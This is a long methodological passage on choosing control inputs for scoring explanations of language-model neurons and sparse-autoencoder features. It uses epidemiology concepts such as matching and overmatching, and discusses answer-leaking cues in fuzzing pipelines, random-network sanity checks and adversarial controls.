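Mansournia and colleagues warn that, in medicine, the data needed for such weights are often unreliable or unavailable. For a neuron, researchers can use a keyword search to count the passages containing a given word, and recorded activations to count those on which a neighbouring feature fires. Topics are harder to count, because a classifier has to label the whole corpus and will make some mistakes.

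Whether to keep matched pairs separate depends on what they share. Pearce recommends combining pairs with the same value of the matched property, such as the same age group, because separate pairs add noise without reducing bias. Controls matched on a word or a source can be combined. Sibling pairs stay separate because each family is its own stratum, and minimal pairs and passages matched to a single nearest neighbour stay separate for the same reason.

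For such pairs, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes calculating the odds ratio as the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair. In neuron scoring, this is the number of pairs in which the explanation fits only the case, divided by the number in which it fits only the control. The ratio leaves out pairs in which the explanation fits both, although each contains a false alarm. An explanation that fits both members of 90 pairs, only the case in nine and only the control in one would have an odds ratio of 9 but a specificity of 9%. A report should therefore give the counts for all four kinds of pair, including those in which the explanation fits neither member.

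Mansournia and colleagues advise matching on a few strong, well-measured confounders, often only age, sex and perhaps one other. For a neuron, the best property to match on is the one most likely to explain its activity if the proposed explanation is wrong. Each additional property makes matches harder to find, and matching on the wrong one can hide a real association, which is called overmatching.

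Even well-chosen matched controls test only the rival explanations that someone has thought of or that a similarity measure has found. Twenty controls containing "stop" are enough to refute the explanation that the neuron encodes the word "stop", but showing that the correct explanation is precise takes a far larger random sample from the rest of the corpus.

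## Overmatching

A researcher who suspects that an insult neuron is really responding to the word "you" can choose controls that also contain "you". If the suspicion is wrong, this matching is unnecessary and can make a correct explanation look much weaker than it is, a mistake epidemiologists call overmatching.

### Three ways to match too much

Matching can waste data, bias the result, or make suitable controls too hard to find. Wacholder and colleagues call the first two problems "overmatching" and list the third as a separate drawback.

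The standard example of waste is a study of smoking and lung cancer that matches on yellow fingers. Smoking stains the fingers, but the stains don't cause cancer, so the study doesn't need to correct for them. Nearly everyone with yellow fingers smokes, so comparing these people with one another reveals little about smoking. Breslow calculated the loss of precision for an exposure found in 30% of people and a harmless factor found in half of them. When the odds ratio between the exposure and the factor is 10, matching on the factor raises the variance of the estimate by 26% to 44%, depending on how strongly the exposure affects the disease.

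Matching biases the result when the matched property lies on the causal path from exposure to disease. Oestrogen can cause endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, which can lead to cancer. If researchers match on hyperplasia, they hold constant the step through which oestrogen causes harm, so oestrogen looks safer than it is. Stratifying by hyperplasia doesn't help because it makes the same comparison. Breslow gives the example of a study of blood pressure drugs and heart attacks that matches patients on blood pressure measured after treatment began, and he calls the resulting data "completely useless" for estimating the drugs' effect.

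The third problem is that matching takes effort, and researchers may have to drop cases that have no match. Mansournia and colleagues point out that the same effort could go into recruiting more unmatched controls, which may give a more precise estimate.

Pearce imagines a study of poverty and death in which each person who died has a living sibling as a control. Poverty runs in families, so the control usually matches the person who died on poverty too. The two groups therefore contain about the same share of poor people, and poverty appears to have little to do with death. Controlling for family in the analysis removes this bias but can't recover the lost information, because only pairs in which one sibling is poor and the other isn't contribute to the odds ratio. If the siblings were both poor or both not poor in 950 of 1,000 pairs, the result would depend on the other 50.

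Siblings can still be a reasonable choice because, as Mansournia and colleagues note, they partly account for genes and childhood environment, which are difficult to measure.

### The insult neuron

Suppose 90 of the 100 passages that activate a neuron are insults, compared with 1% of the passages that don't activate it. The word "you" occurs in 80% of insults and 10% of other text, but has no effect of its own on the neuron.

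With 100 random controls, we expect one to be an insult, and the odds ratio is (90 × 99) / (10 × 1) = 891. We don't need to correct for "you", because it doesn't affect activation once we know whether a passage is an insult.

A researcher who matches on "you" anyway needs 73 controls that contain the word, because 72 of the active insults and one other active passage contain it. About 7.5% of inactive passages with "you" are insults, so the matched controls contain more insults than random controls. The table shows rounded expected counts and odds ratios calculated from the unrounded counts.

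| Controls | Active insults | Other active | Inactive insults | Other inactive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 | 10 | 1 | 99 | 891 |
| Matched, with "you" | 72 | 1 | 5.46 | 67.54 | 891 |
| Matched, without "you" | 18 | 9 | 0.06 | 26.94 | 891 |
| Matched, pooled | 90 | 10 | 5.52 | 94.48 | 154 |

Pooling the matched controls cuts the odds ratio to about 154. Stratifying on "you" brings it back to 891, just as stratifying by age restored the odds ratio in Pearce's example. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* found that this correction loses some precision when the matched factor has no direct effect on the outcome.

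For the insult neuron, matching raises the variance of the log odds ratio by only about 1% over random controls in a large sample with these proportions, because it also supplies more of the scarce inactive insults. Neither design is dependable with just 100 controls. A random sample contains no insults 37% of the time, and the matched controls without "you" contain none 94% of the time.

With matching on "you", the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.5%, but balanced accuracy falls only from 0.945 to 0.922. A researcher who reports only balanced accuracy might conclude that the matching made no difference.

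### Controls that contain the concept

Now suppose the researcher matches on insults themselves. Ninety of the 100 controls are then insults, as are 90 of the 100 cases. The explanation "insults" has a recall of 0.9, a specificity of 0.1 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

This score is an artefact, because any explanation gets 0.5 when cases and controls are matched on whether it fits. Stratifying on fit doesn't help, because the explanation fits either every passage in a stratum or none of them. The explanation's precision depends on how many inactive passages in the corpus are insults. If the corpus has 100 active and 1,000 inactive passages, ten of the inactive ones are insults and precision is 90%. With 100,000 inactive passages, 1,000 are insults and precision is 8%, but the matched score is still 0.5.

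The explanation "the word 'stop'" was also guaranteed to score 0.5, because every control contained "stop". The evidence against it came instead from the number of passages that contained the word but didn't activate the neuron, and from a rival explanation's perfect score on the same controls.

A related problem arises when the controls are texts that activate a similar feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled SAE features. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". McCann proposes a test in which a judge compares a text that activates only the target feature with one that activates only a similar feature. If both features respond to plural nouns, that label should score about 0.5.

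That low score would be evidence against the claim that the label distinguishes the feature from its neighbour, but not against the claim that the feature responds to plural nouns. McCann estimates that comparing each feature with eight neighbours, using four pairs of texts for each, would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score.

McCann's alternative, which needs less compute, divides a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same label. A "plural nouns" feature that scored 0.95 would drop to 0.009. The 101 features with that label come from two models and 18 layers, so much of the penalty would be unrelated to whether the label is accurate or distinguishes the feature from others in its own SAE.

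### Controls that share part of the concept

Matching on the word "idiot" is harder to judge. An insult usually has an abusive word and a target. If every case and control contains "idiot", the abusive word doesn't vary, so the test measures whether the target matters. The controls might include a review of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot* and a man's description of his own mistake.

Suppose the scorer marks 90 of 100 active passages as insults, but also 80 of 100 inactive ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.55. This score shows that once "idiot" is present, it makes little difference to the neuron whether the passage insults anyone. Applying the score to "insults" in general would produce an artefact, because abusive words account for much of the difference between insults and ordinary text, and the matching has removed that difference.

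Some words almost always occur with the concept being tested, so baseline inputs matched on those words usually express the concept too. For example, nearly every passage containing "hello" is a greeting, so matching on "hello" would give the explanation "greetings" a specificity near zero whatever the neuron encodes.

### Controls that share a consequence

Insults often provoke angry replies. Suppose such replies follow 80% of insults and appear in 2% of passages without an insult. Suppose also that a neuron fires on half of the passages with an angry reply and on one in 1,000 of those without one, in both cases regardless of whether the passage contains an insult.

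Across the corpus, the neuron fires on 40% of passages with insults and 1.1% of other passages, an odds ratio of about 60. With controls matched on angry replies, the odds ratio is 1 whether the researcher pools the data or stratifies. The angry reply has the same role here as hyperplasia in the study of oestrogen.

The ratio of 1 is an artefact if the claim is that insults predict when the neuron fires, since they do. But if the claim is that the neuron responds to the insult itself, the ratio shows that the claim is false. A researcher therefore has to state the claim before deciding whether to match on a consequence.

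Mansournia and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. In a study of prenatal deaths, the control for each death might be the next surviving birth at the same hospital. But the exposure under study may affect which hospital a woman chooses, and the hospital may affect the baby's survival. Correcting the resulting bias would require knowing the total number of births at each hospital. For the neuron, weighting the controls by how common angry replies are among inactive passages would recover the odds ratio of 60.

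### Contaminated controls

Some controls are contaminated because they contain the concept, though too weakly to activate the unit. They are like people with early, undiagnosed disease in the healthy group of a medical study.

Researchers turn a graded quantity into a yes-or-no label when they classify a passage or token as active or inactive. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a passage as active if the feature exceeds zero on any token. In an SAE with a ReLU, passages that peak at −0.1 and −5 before the ReLU both count as inactive. The cut-off can also vary between studies. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) marks a token as active if its value before thresholding exceeds a chosen level, whereas the format it adapts sets the cut-off at 30% of the highest activation in the example.

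TopK SAEs, such as those Delisle and Tan trained, keep only the k largest feature values on each token (64 in that study) and set the others to zero. A feature can therefore respond fairly strongly to a mild insult and still count as inactive because 64 other features had larger values.

Random controls contain few such passages, just as CoSy's controls contained few photographs of the neuron's own class. Searching for controls that resemble the active passages can bring in far more such passages.

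Suppose such a search for the insult neuron returns 100 inactive passages, 60 of them mild insults such as "you're a bit slow today". Specificity is 0.40 and balanced accuracy is 0.65. Suppose a slightly lower activation threshold would count 50 of the mild insults as active and change nothing else in the test. The explanation would then fit 140 of 150 active passages and 10 of 50 inactive ones, and balanced accuracy would rise to 0.87 with the same neuron and the same explanation.

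Whether 0.65 is a fair score depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If it describes when the feature is active, the test is right to count the mild insults as false positives, because the SAE's reconstruction doesn't use the feature on those passages. If it describes what the feature's direction represents, the mild insults support the explanation, but the test counts them against it.

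Recording the unit's values before thresholding helps distinguish contamination from an explanation that is too broad. If mild insults have values just below the threshold while other inactive passages are far below it, contamination is likely. If the two groups have similar values, the unit isn't responding to mild insults and the explanation is too broad.

### Are harder controls always better?

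The case for making controls as hard as possible runs roughly as follows:

1. Explanations are often too broad, and random controls rarely reveal it.
2. Controls that resemble the active passages reveal it more often.
3. Any property that the controls share with the active passages is a rival to the explanation, so holding it constant removes only error.
4. Therefore, the more closely the controls resemble the active passages, the more accurate the score.

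The first premise is well supported. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned of the problem and called precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 simulations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned feature descriptions into text-matching rules. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper suggests better hard negatives as one remedy. The second premise is also usually true, as the "stop" example and the scores with close controls showed.

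The third premise is false. The word "idiot" is part of the concept, a mild insult is a weak example of it, and an angry reply is a consequence of it. The word "you" is neither part of the concept nor a rival explanation. Holding any of these constant can lower the score of a correct explanation.

Making the controls even more similar to the active passages makes the problem worse. A control identical to an active passage would also activate the unit, so it couldn't be a control. The closest available controls may differ from the active passages only in how far they are from the threshold, and we shouldn't expect a short explanation to predict that difference.

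Overmatching is often a safe error because it only makes explanations look worse, but *Case–control matching on confounders revisited* (2023) shows that this isn't guaranteed. If several confounders need controlling and researchers match on only one, the remaining bias can exaggerate an association or make one appear where none exists. The paper also rejects the common belief that matching on a property linked to the exposure always makes the two groups' exposures more alike.

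A better defence of hard controls is that readers can see and debate a bad match, while an unmatched confounder stays hidden. If a paper states that every control contains "you", a reader can object and recalculate the result by stratum. Readers may not think to check the passages' sources when random controls give a high score because the active passages come from forums.

This is a good reason to match on properties that people can name, such as a word or a source. It is a weaker reason to match on embedding similarity, because the researcher may not know which properties the controls share. If the controls are chosen through neighbouring SAE features, retraining the SAE can also change which features are neighbours. In five models whose activations lay mostly along one direction, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second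 training run.

Researchers can still check for an unmatched confounder later if they have stored the passages, whereas a medical researcher can't easily go back and ask patients a question that nobody thought of at the time. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, notes that researchers can undo an unnecessary adjustment during the analysis, but not unnecessary matching in the design. Random controls therefore leave researchers more choice about what to adjust for, provided the full text is saved and the sample is large enough to include the passages that matter.

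### Deciding whether to match

A large difference in how often a property occurs in active and inactive passages isn't enough reason to match on it. "You" occurs in 73% of the insult neuron's active passages and about 11% of its inactive ones, yet matching on it serves no purpose. Mansournia and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should match on whatever differs between cases and controls. Wacholder and colleagues would match only on risk factors that need controlling and aren't themselves of scientific interest.

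For a neuron, that advice becomes four questions:

1. **Is the property part of the concept?** If removing it would change whether the concept is present, don't match on it, unless the claim concerns only the rest of the concept.
2. **Does the concept bring the property about?** If so, don't match on it, unless the claim is that the unit responds to the concept apart from that consequence.
3. **Does the property affect the unit when the concept stays the same?** If not, leave it unmatched.
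4. **Are there enough matches?** If many active passages have no match, use a larger random sample or match more loosely.

Here are the answers for the insult neuron, assuming for the last row that informal style raises its activation even without an insult.

| Property | Part of the concept? | Consequence? | Own effect on the neuron? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | No | No | No | Leave unmatched |
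| "Idiot" | Yes | No | Possibly | Match only to test whether the target matters |
| Angry reply | No | Yes | Possibly | Match only to test the insult apart from the reply |
| Informal style | No | No | Yes | Match, then stratify |

The third question is much easier to answer for neurons than for patients, because a researcher can use minimal pairs. Changing "you idiot" to "that idiot" keeps the insult and removes "you". If the activation hardly changes across a few dozen such edits, "you" has little effect on the neuron when an insult is present. The researcher should also add "you" to passages without insults. The neuron will stay inactive on most of these either way, so its values before thresholding are more useful than a count of the passages that activate it.

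For the fourth question, the researcher should count the active passages that have no match before dropping any. If 40 of the insult neuron's 100 active passages had no match and all 40 were insults, recall on the remaining 60 would be 50 / 60, or 0.83, instead of the 0.90 found on all 100. Calculating recall on all 100 avoids this error.

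## Controls that give the answer away

Even well-matched controls can ruin a test if the researcher prepares them differently from the cases. A scorer may then tell the two groups apart by their format, without using the explanation.

Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, describe a medical case in which a laboratory reported that protein patterns in blood could diagnose ovarian cancer almost perfectly. In one of the laboratory's datasets, 18 measurements picked at random also separated patients from controls almost perfectly. Two measurements from unstable parts of the signal separated them perfectly. The laboratory stated on its website that it had not randomised these samples. In a later experiment it ran all the controls before any of the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown mainly affected the later samples. The laboratory replied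 that it had planned this order, but a perfect score from such a design can't show that the test detects cancer.

### Comparable accuracy

Wacholder and colleagues' principle of comparable accuracy is that measurement errors should be equally common in cases and controls. Preparing the two groups differently violates this principle. Medical researchers usually try to follow it by handling all samples alike and hiding which group each came from. In *Risk factor for breast cancer development under exposure to bovine leukemia virus*, for example, blinded investigators processed every sample identically.

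Shuffling the passages in a neuron-scoring test hides which ones activate the neuron only if their format doesn't reveal it. A scorer relying on a worthless explanation would get a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If the format indicates the right answer 98% of the time, and the scorer follows it on half of the items and relies on the explanation for the rest, balanced accuracy rises to 0.74. Errors equally common in activating and non-activating passages could not have produced that increase.

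### Position, marks and order

In October 2026, Chen showed that test items in several public pipelines reveal the answer in this way. Most of the evidence comes from Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, in which the scorer judges marked tokens. Chen used 1,001 runs covering 500 random features from one GPT-2 small SAE. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly all of them.

The scorers' average balanced accuracy was 0.838. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the explanation or the text, gave 0.979.

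The first cue is the position of the marked tokens. The pipeline cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the centre token in 91.3% of these passages. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the centre. In the controls, a random number generator picks the tokens to mark, but the pipeline resets it to the same seed each time, so the marks are in the same places in every control and almost never on the centre.

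Centring would also inflate simulation scores on these passages. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. If a feature fires only on centre tokens, the correlation is

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

where π is the share of tokens that are at the centre and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Suppose 20 passages have a centre activation of 10 and five controls have 0. Then π = 1/17, κ = 0.5 and r = 0.89, whatever the explanation says.

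The number of marks is the second cue. Although Neuronpedia describes the proportion of marked tokens as the same in both groups, Chen found an average of 3.6 marks in controls and 1.9 in activating passages. The pipeline bases the number for controls on all active tokens, including those too weak to get a mark in the activating passages.

These extra marks can raise the score even if the scorer uses the explanation. Under the fuzzing prompt from Paulo and colleagues, a passage is correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. Suppose an explanation is so broad that it fits half of all tokens. A control with two random marks would pass a quarter of the time, and one with four would pass a sixteenth of the time. Specificity would rise from 0.75 to 0.94 with the same explanation.

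The cues differ between pipelines. The next table gives balanced accuracy for fuzzing, including on items that Chen built with EleutherAI's delphi software. Positions are numbered from 0.

| Test items | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Number of marks differs from the controls' | 0.969 | 0.838 |
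| Gemma-2-2B, 27 runs | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 27 runs | Number of marks differs from the controls' | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | Position 24 has no mark | 0.978 | not scored |

The Gemma passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere in them, so the centre rule barely beats chance. The number of marks still gives the answer away. With delphi's default settings, every control has a mark at position 24. Centring the passages puts the peak there too, so a mark at that position no longer distinguishes them from the controls. But the controls then have a second mark at a fixed position, and checking for it gives a score of 0.994.

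Some of these results depend on marks that Neuronpedia doesn't store, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version it had used. A wrong version would change only the positions of the marks in the controls. If those positions were uniformly random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers on just 523 of the 1,001 GPT-2 runs. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't use positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

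The third cue is the order of the sequences in OpenAI's simulation data, where each neuron's five top-activating sequences come first. Predicting 1 on every token of those five and 0 on the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4's input didn't include the order, so it can't have used this cue. But the comparison shows that a simulator can score well by identifying which sequences activate a neuron, without identifying which tokens do.

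To separate these two abilities, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within sequences and r_b is the correlation between sequence averages. The share of variance between sequences is η² for the true activations and η̂² for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each sequence's average activation for every token in it would score exactly η, which averages 0.288 for these neurons. Reporting the first term separately shows how much of a score comes from finding the right tokens.

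### A limit on rules that use only the marks

Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently the marks are distributed in cases and controls. It is the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between the share of cases and the share of controls with a pattern in the set. In delphi's default items, every control has a mark at position 24, but only 4.3% of cases do. TV is therefore at least 0.957, and a rule that uses only the marks can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.98. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5.

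This suggests a simple fix, which Chen derived but did not test. Each control would be marked at the same positions as a random passage of the same length that activates the same feature. This would remove the cues from both the position and the number of marks.

Marking words in the control passages would not remove every shortcut. The marks might cover a natural phrase such as "tight end" in an activating passage, but fall on "about" and "men" in a control. A scorer could guess that the natural phrase is the right answer without using the explanation.

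### Do scorers use the cues?

Even if a rule can use a cue, a language model might not. Researchers had the same debate about natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Classifiers given only the hypothesis beat chance, so the data contained shortcuts. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) then edited the context to change the correct answer and found that models given the full input did use the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a broader study, found that such models may still rely on shortcuts, depending on the task and data.

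Chen's evidence on fuzzing is similarly mixed. For the first 50 features on Neuronpedia, each of three scorers had only 16 items on which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five controls with a marked centre. The scorers therefore weren't just following the centre mark, but 16 items are too few to rule out some influence. Scorers also tended to do better on features where the number of marks was more revealing. They might have used that cue, or sharply firing features might be easier to explain.

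Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens would activate a feature. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 for the same model trained without explanations. On passages without the position cue, the correlation for the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Scores on natural windows

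To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token windows from web text, with the peak at a random place in each. The set had about five activating and five random windows for each of 49 features. Predicting activity at the centre gave a correlation of 0.003, and predicting it at the best single position for all features gave 0.015.

Windows like these have to include the special token that marks the start of a text for GPT-2. Adding it raised the median correlation between activations on the stored passages and Neuronpedia's values from 0.08 to 0.98. The correlation was low without the token because the SAE responded mostly to the first position.

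The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score averaged 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the natural windows, and was lower on the natural windows for 44 of the 49 features. The cue may not explain the whole drop, since the natural windows are longer and include a larger share of random passages.

Jev was nevertheless using the explanations. When Chen gave each feature another feature's explanation, the score on natural windows fell to 0.013. An open model with 8 billion parameters also used them, scoring 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

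Shuffled explanations can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought to write a rule for, but they can miss a cue that helps only alongside a plausible explanation. A scorer given an irrelevant explanation may answer "no" to everything, whatever the format. When Chen joined stored passages together, which kept a position cue, Jev scored 0.476 with the right explanations and 0.021 with shuffled ones. The low shuffled score did not reveal that 0.476 was well above Jev's score on natural windows. Chen therefore recommends also reporting the best rule that ignores the explanation and answers from how the items were built.

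### What this means for published rankings

Scores can be too high without changing which features rank highest. Chen decided in advance to call the cue harmful if Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural windows. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the natural windows, so the test didn't show harm.

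The test could have missed a moderate effect. On artificial scores that mixed the two influences, it detected harm every time only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.7. Two halves of the same set of passages gave rankings that correlated at about 0.9, so with a correlation of 0.73, some features may have changed rank. Either the cue or the differences in length and composition could explain such changes.

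The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, and a fuzzing score of 0.84 from one pipeline shouldn't be compared with 0.80 from another. Chen's results give no reason to reverse a published ranking of features from a single pipeline, but they don't show that such rankings are reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rankings can change when researchers draw new activating examples. Comparisons between SAEs are still untested. They might be biased in favour of an SAE whose features fire more sharply, since it might benefit more from centred passages.

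### Baseline inputs and baseline comparisons

Shuffling explanations is a baseline comparison, which is different from choosing baseline inputs. In a baseline comparison, the researcher chooses and prepares inputs the same way but replaces something else, such as the explanations, with a random or meaningless version.

| Replaced part | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The score doesn't depend on the explanation |
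| Network's weights | The score doesn't require anything the network learned |
| Part of the SAE | The score doesn't require that part to be trained |

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) popularised such tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's answer. It compared maps from trained networks with maps from random networks and networks trained on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods produced maps that depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data.

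*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people. It argues that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternatives, such as random networks, and that different alternatives answer different questions. It also warns against measuring one thing and making a claim about another.

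### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. They used fuzzing to score explanations of 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively worse in smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random models.

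Another comparison replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Its scores were near chance, which helps explain the main result. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that token. Fresh noise removes this similarity.

The near-chance scores are also weak evidence that the scorer wasn't mostly following the marks. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on EleutherAI's software and prepared the noise features the same way as the others, so a scorer that mostly followed the marks should have done well on the noise features too. But the scores don't rule out a cue that helps only when the explanation is plausible.

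Features from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens. One responded to "papers", and its explanation correctly mentioned that word. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had high scores. Heap and colleagues measured this range with entropy, which is higher when a feature's activation is spread over more tokens. They claim that average scores can hide this difference, not that SAEs learn nothing from training.

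### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder holds the features' directions. The team tested three versions:

- a decoder fixed at random directions;
- a decoder that could change, as long as each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point;
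- an encoder with fixed random directions, where only the activation thresholds and the decoder could learn.

A language model wrote explanations for 200 features per SAE, and another judged 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages for each feature. Accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

The strongest interpretability result comes from the second version, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. That version's encoder was fully trained, so the explanations had to predict learned activations. Its decoder could also learn a lot, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

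Freezing the encoder tests more directly whether random activation patterns can score well, and that version did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The metric therefore separated learned activation patterns from mostly random ones, although 30% is still a lot for features whose encoder directions were never trained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

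### The metric, the controls or the units?

A high score for the "papers" feature is correct, because the explanation predicts when the feature fires and fuzzing measures only that. But the score isn't evidence that the network learned something useful.

The controls are partly responsible. Another feature from a random network fired on "small" in all three top examples that Heap and colleagues list, but its explanation mentioned size adjectives and the nouns they describe. If the feature fires only on "small", passages with "large" would show that this explanation is too broad, but random controls would seldom include enough of them. The test by Korznikov and colleagues also used random controls, so it has the same weakness.

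Harder controls would not solve the whole problem, because the test would still measure only how well an explanation predicts activations, not whether the network learned the feature. The explanation "the word 'papers'" is correct, so it would score well however closely the control inputs resembled the real ones. Features for single words might gain an advantage over more abstract features, whose boundaries are harder to describe.

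A random version scoring as well is also not enough reason to dismiss the units. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of random-network tests depend on the data. When images were designed so that only one of several objects determined the label, two saliency methods gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For SAEs, an average over features may fail to distinguish the two networks because so many features in both respond to single words.

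A fairer comparison would group features by how many different tokens activate them, then compare trained and random networks within each group. Results from Heap and colleagues suggest that the networks would differ in the features that fire on many different tokens. In the random networks, scores generally fell as features fired on more tokens, but the trained network had some features that fired on many and still scored high.

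## Adversarial controls

An adversarial control is an input that a researcher finds or writes to try to refute a stated explanation, so the choice of input depends on that explanation. A sentence about a bus stop is enough to challenge "the word 'stop'", but challenging "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" takes something less obvious, such as "DON'T STOP" in capitals. Matched controls share a property with the activating inputs, such as a word or a topic, and one set can test several explanations. The close negatives that Ma and colleagues picked from a corpus by similarity in 2025 are nearer to matched controls, although they too can refute an explanation.

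Inputs that fit an explanation but don't activate the unit (false alarms) suggest that the explanation is too broad, while inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the explanation (misses) suggest that it is too narrow. An input that activates the unit isn't a control in the usual sense, but a researcher writing new text can't know in advance whether it will activate the unit.

### Sentences written from the explanation

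*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. The sample was 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To look for false alarms, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

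Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. These were some of the best-scoring explanations available, yet the neurons did not activate on about a third of the sentences that fit them. Explanations about spelling and other aspects of form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, though all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to keep a correlation low. Huang and colleagues also show why simulation can miss such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five top-activating passages and only five random ones. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the random passages include it about 0.5% of the time, so the wrong explanation nearly always gets a perfect score. But about half the sentences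 written from the explanation would mention "2001", so precision would be about 0.5.

Precision could also be different in ordinary text. If "2000" is nine times as common as "2001" in the corpus, the neuron fires on 90% of the passages that fit, whereas GPT-3.5's list gives both years the same weight. The 0.64 is therefore an error rate for GPT-3.5's sentences, but we can't apply it to the corpus.

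One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it fired on days only after "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it responded about as strongly when the team replaced words such as "negligible" with opposites such as "drastic".

The team inspected 100 explanations with misses, and at least six involved opposites like these. In most of the others, the neuron fired on something unrelated to the explanation. Such inputs would be hard to guess from the explanation alone, because almost any text fails to fit it, so searching a corpus for text that activates the neuron is usually a better way to find misses.

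Explanations of SAE features have similar problems. He and colleagues describe a feature that Neuronpedia explained as web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation did not activate the feature, but texts written from a narrower one, which named the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Neuronpedia explained another feature as third-person singular verbs, but it fired on "Hates" in film titles.

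### An agent that tests its own explanations

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that writes explanations of a feature and then tests them. GPT-5 reads ten texts that strongly activate the feature and proposes several explanations. For each one, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, runs it through the model being studied and checks the activation. It then accepts, revises or rejects the explanation, or writes another test.

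Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature was that it responds to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a feature that responds to locks in computer code, the agent tried a sentence about a door lock. The feature stayed inactive, so the final explanation excludes ordinary locks.

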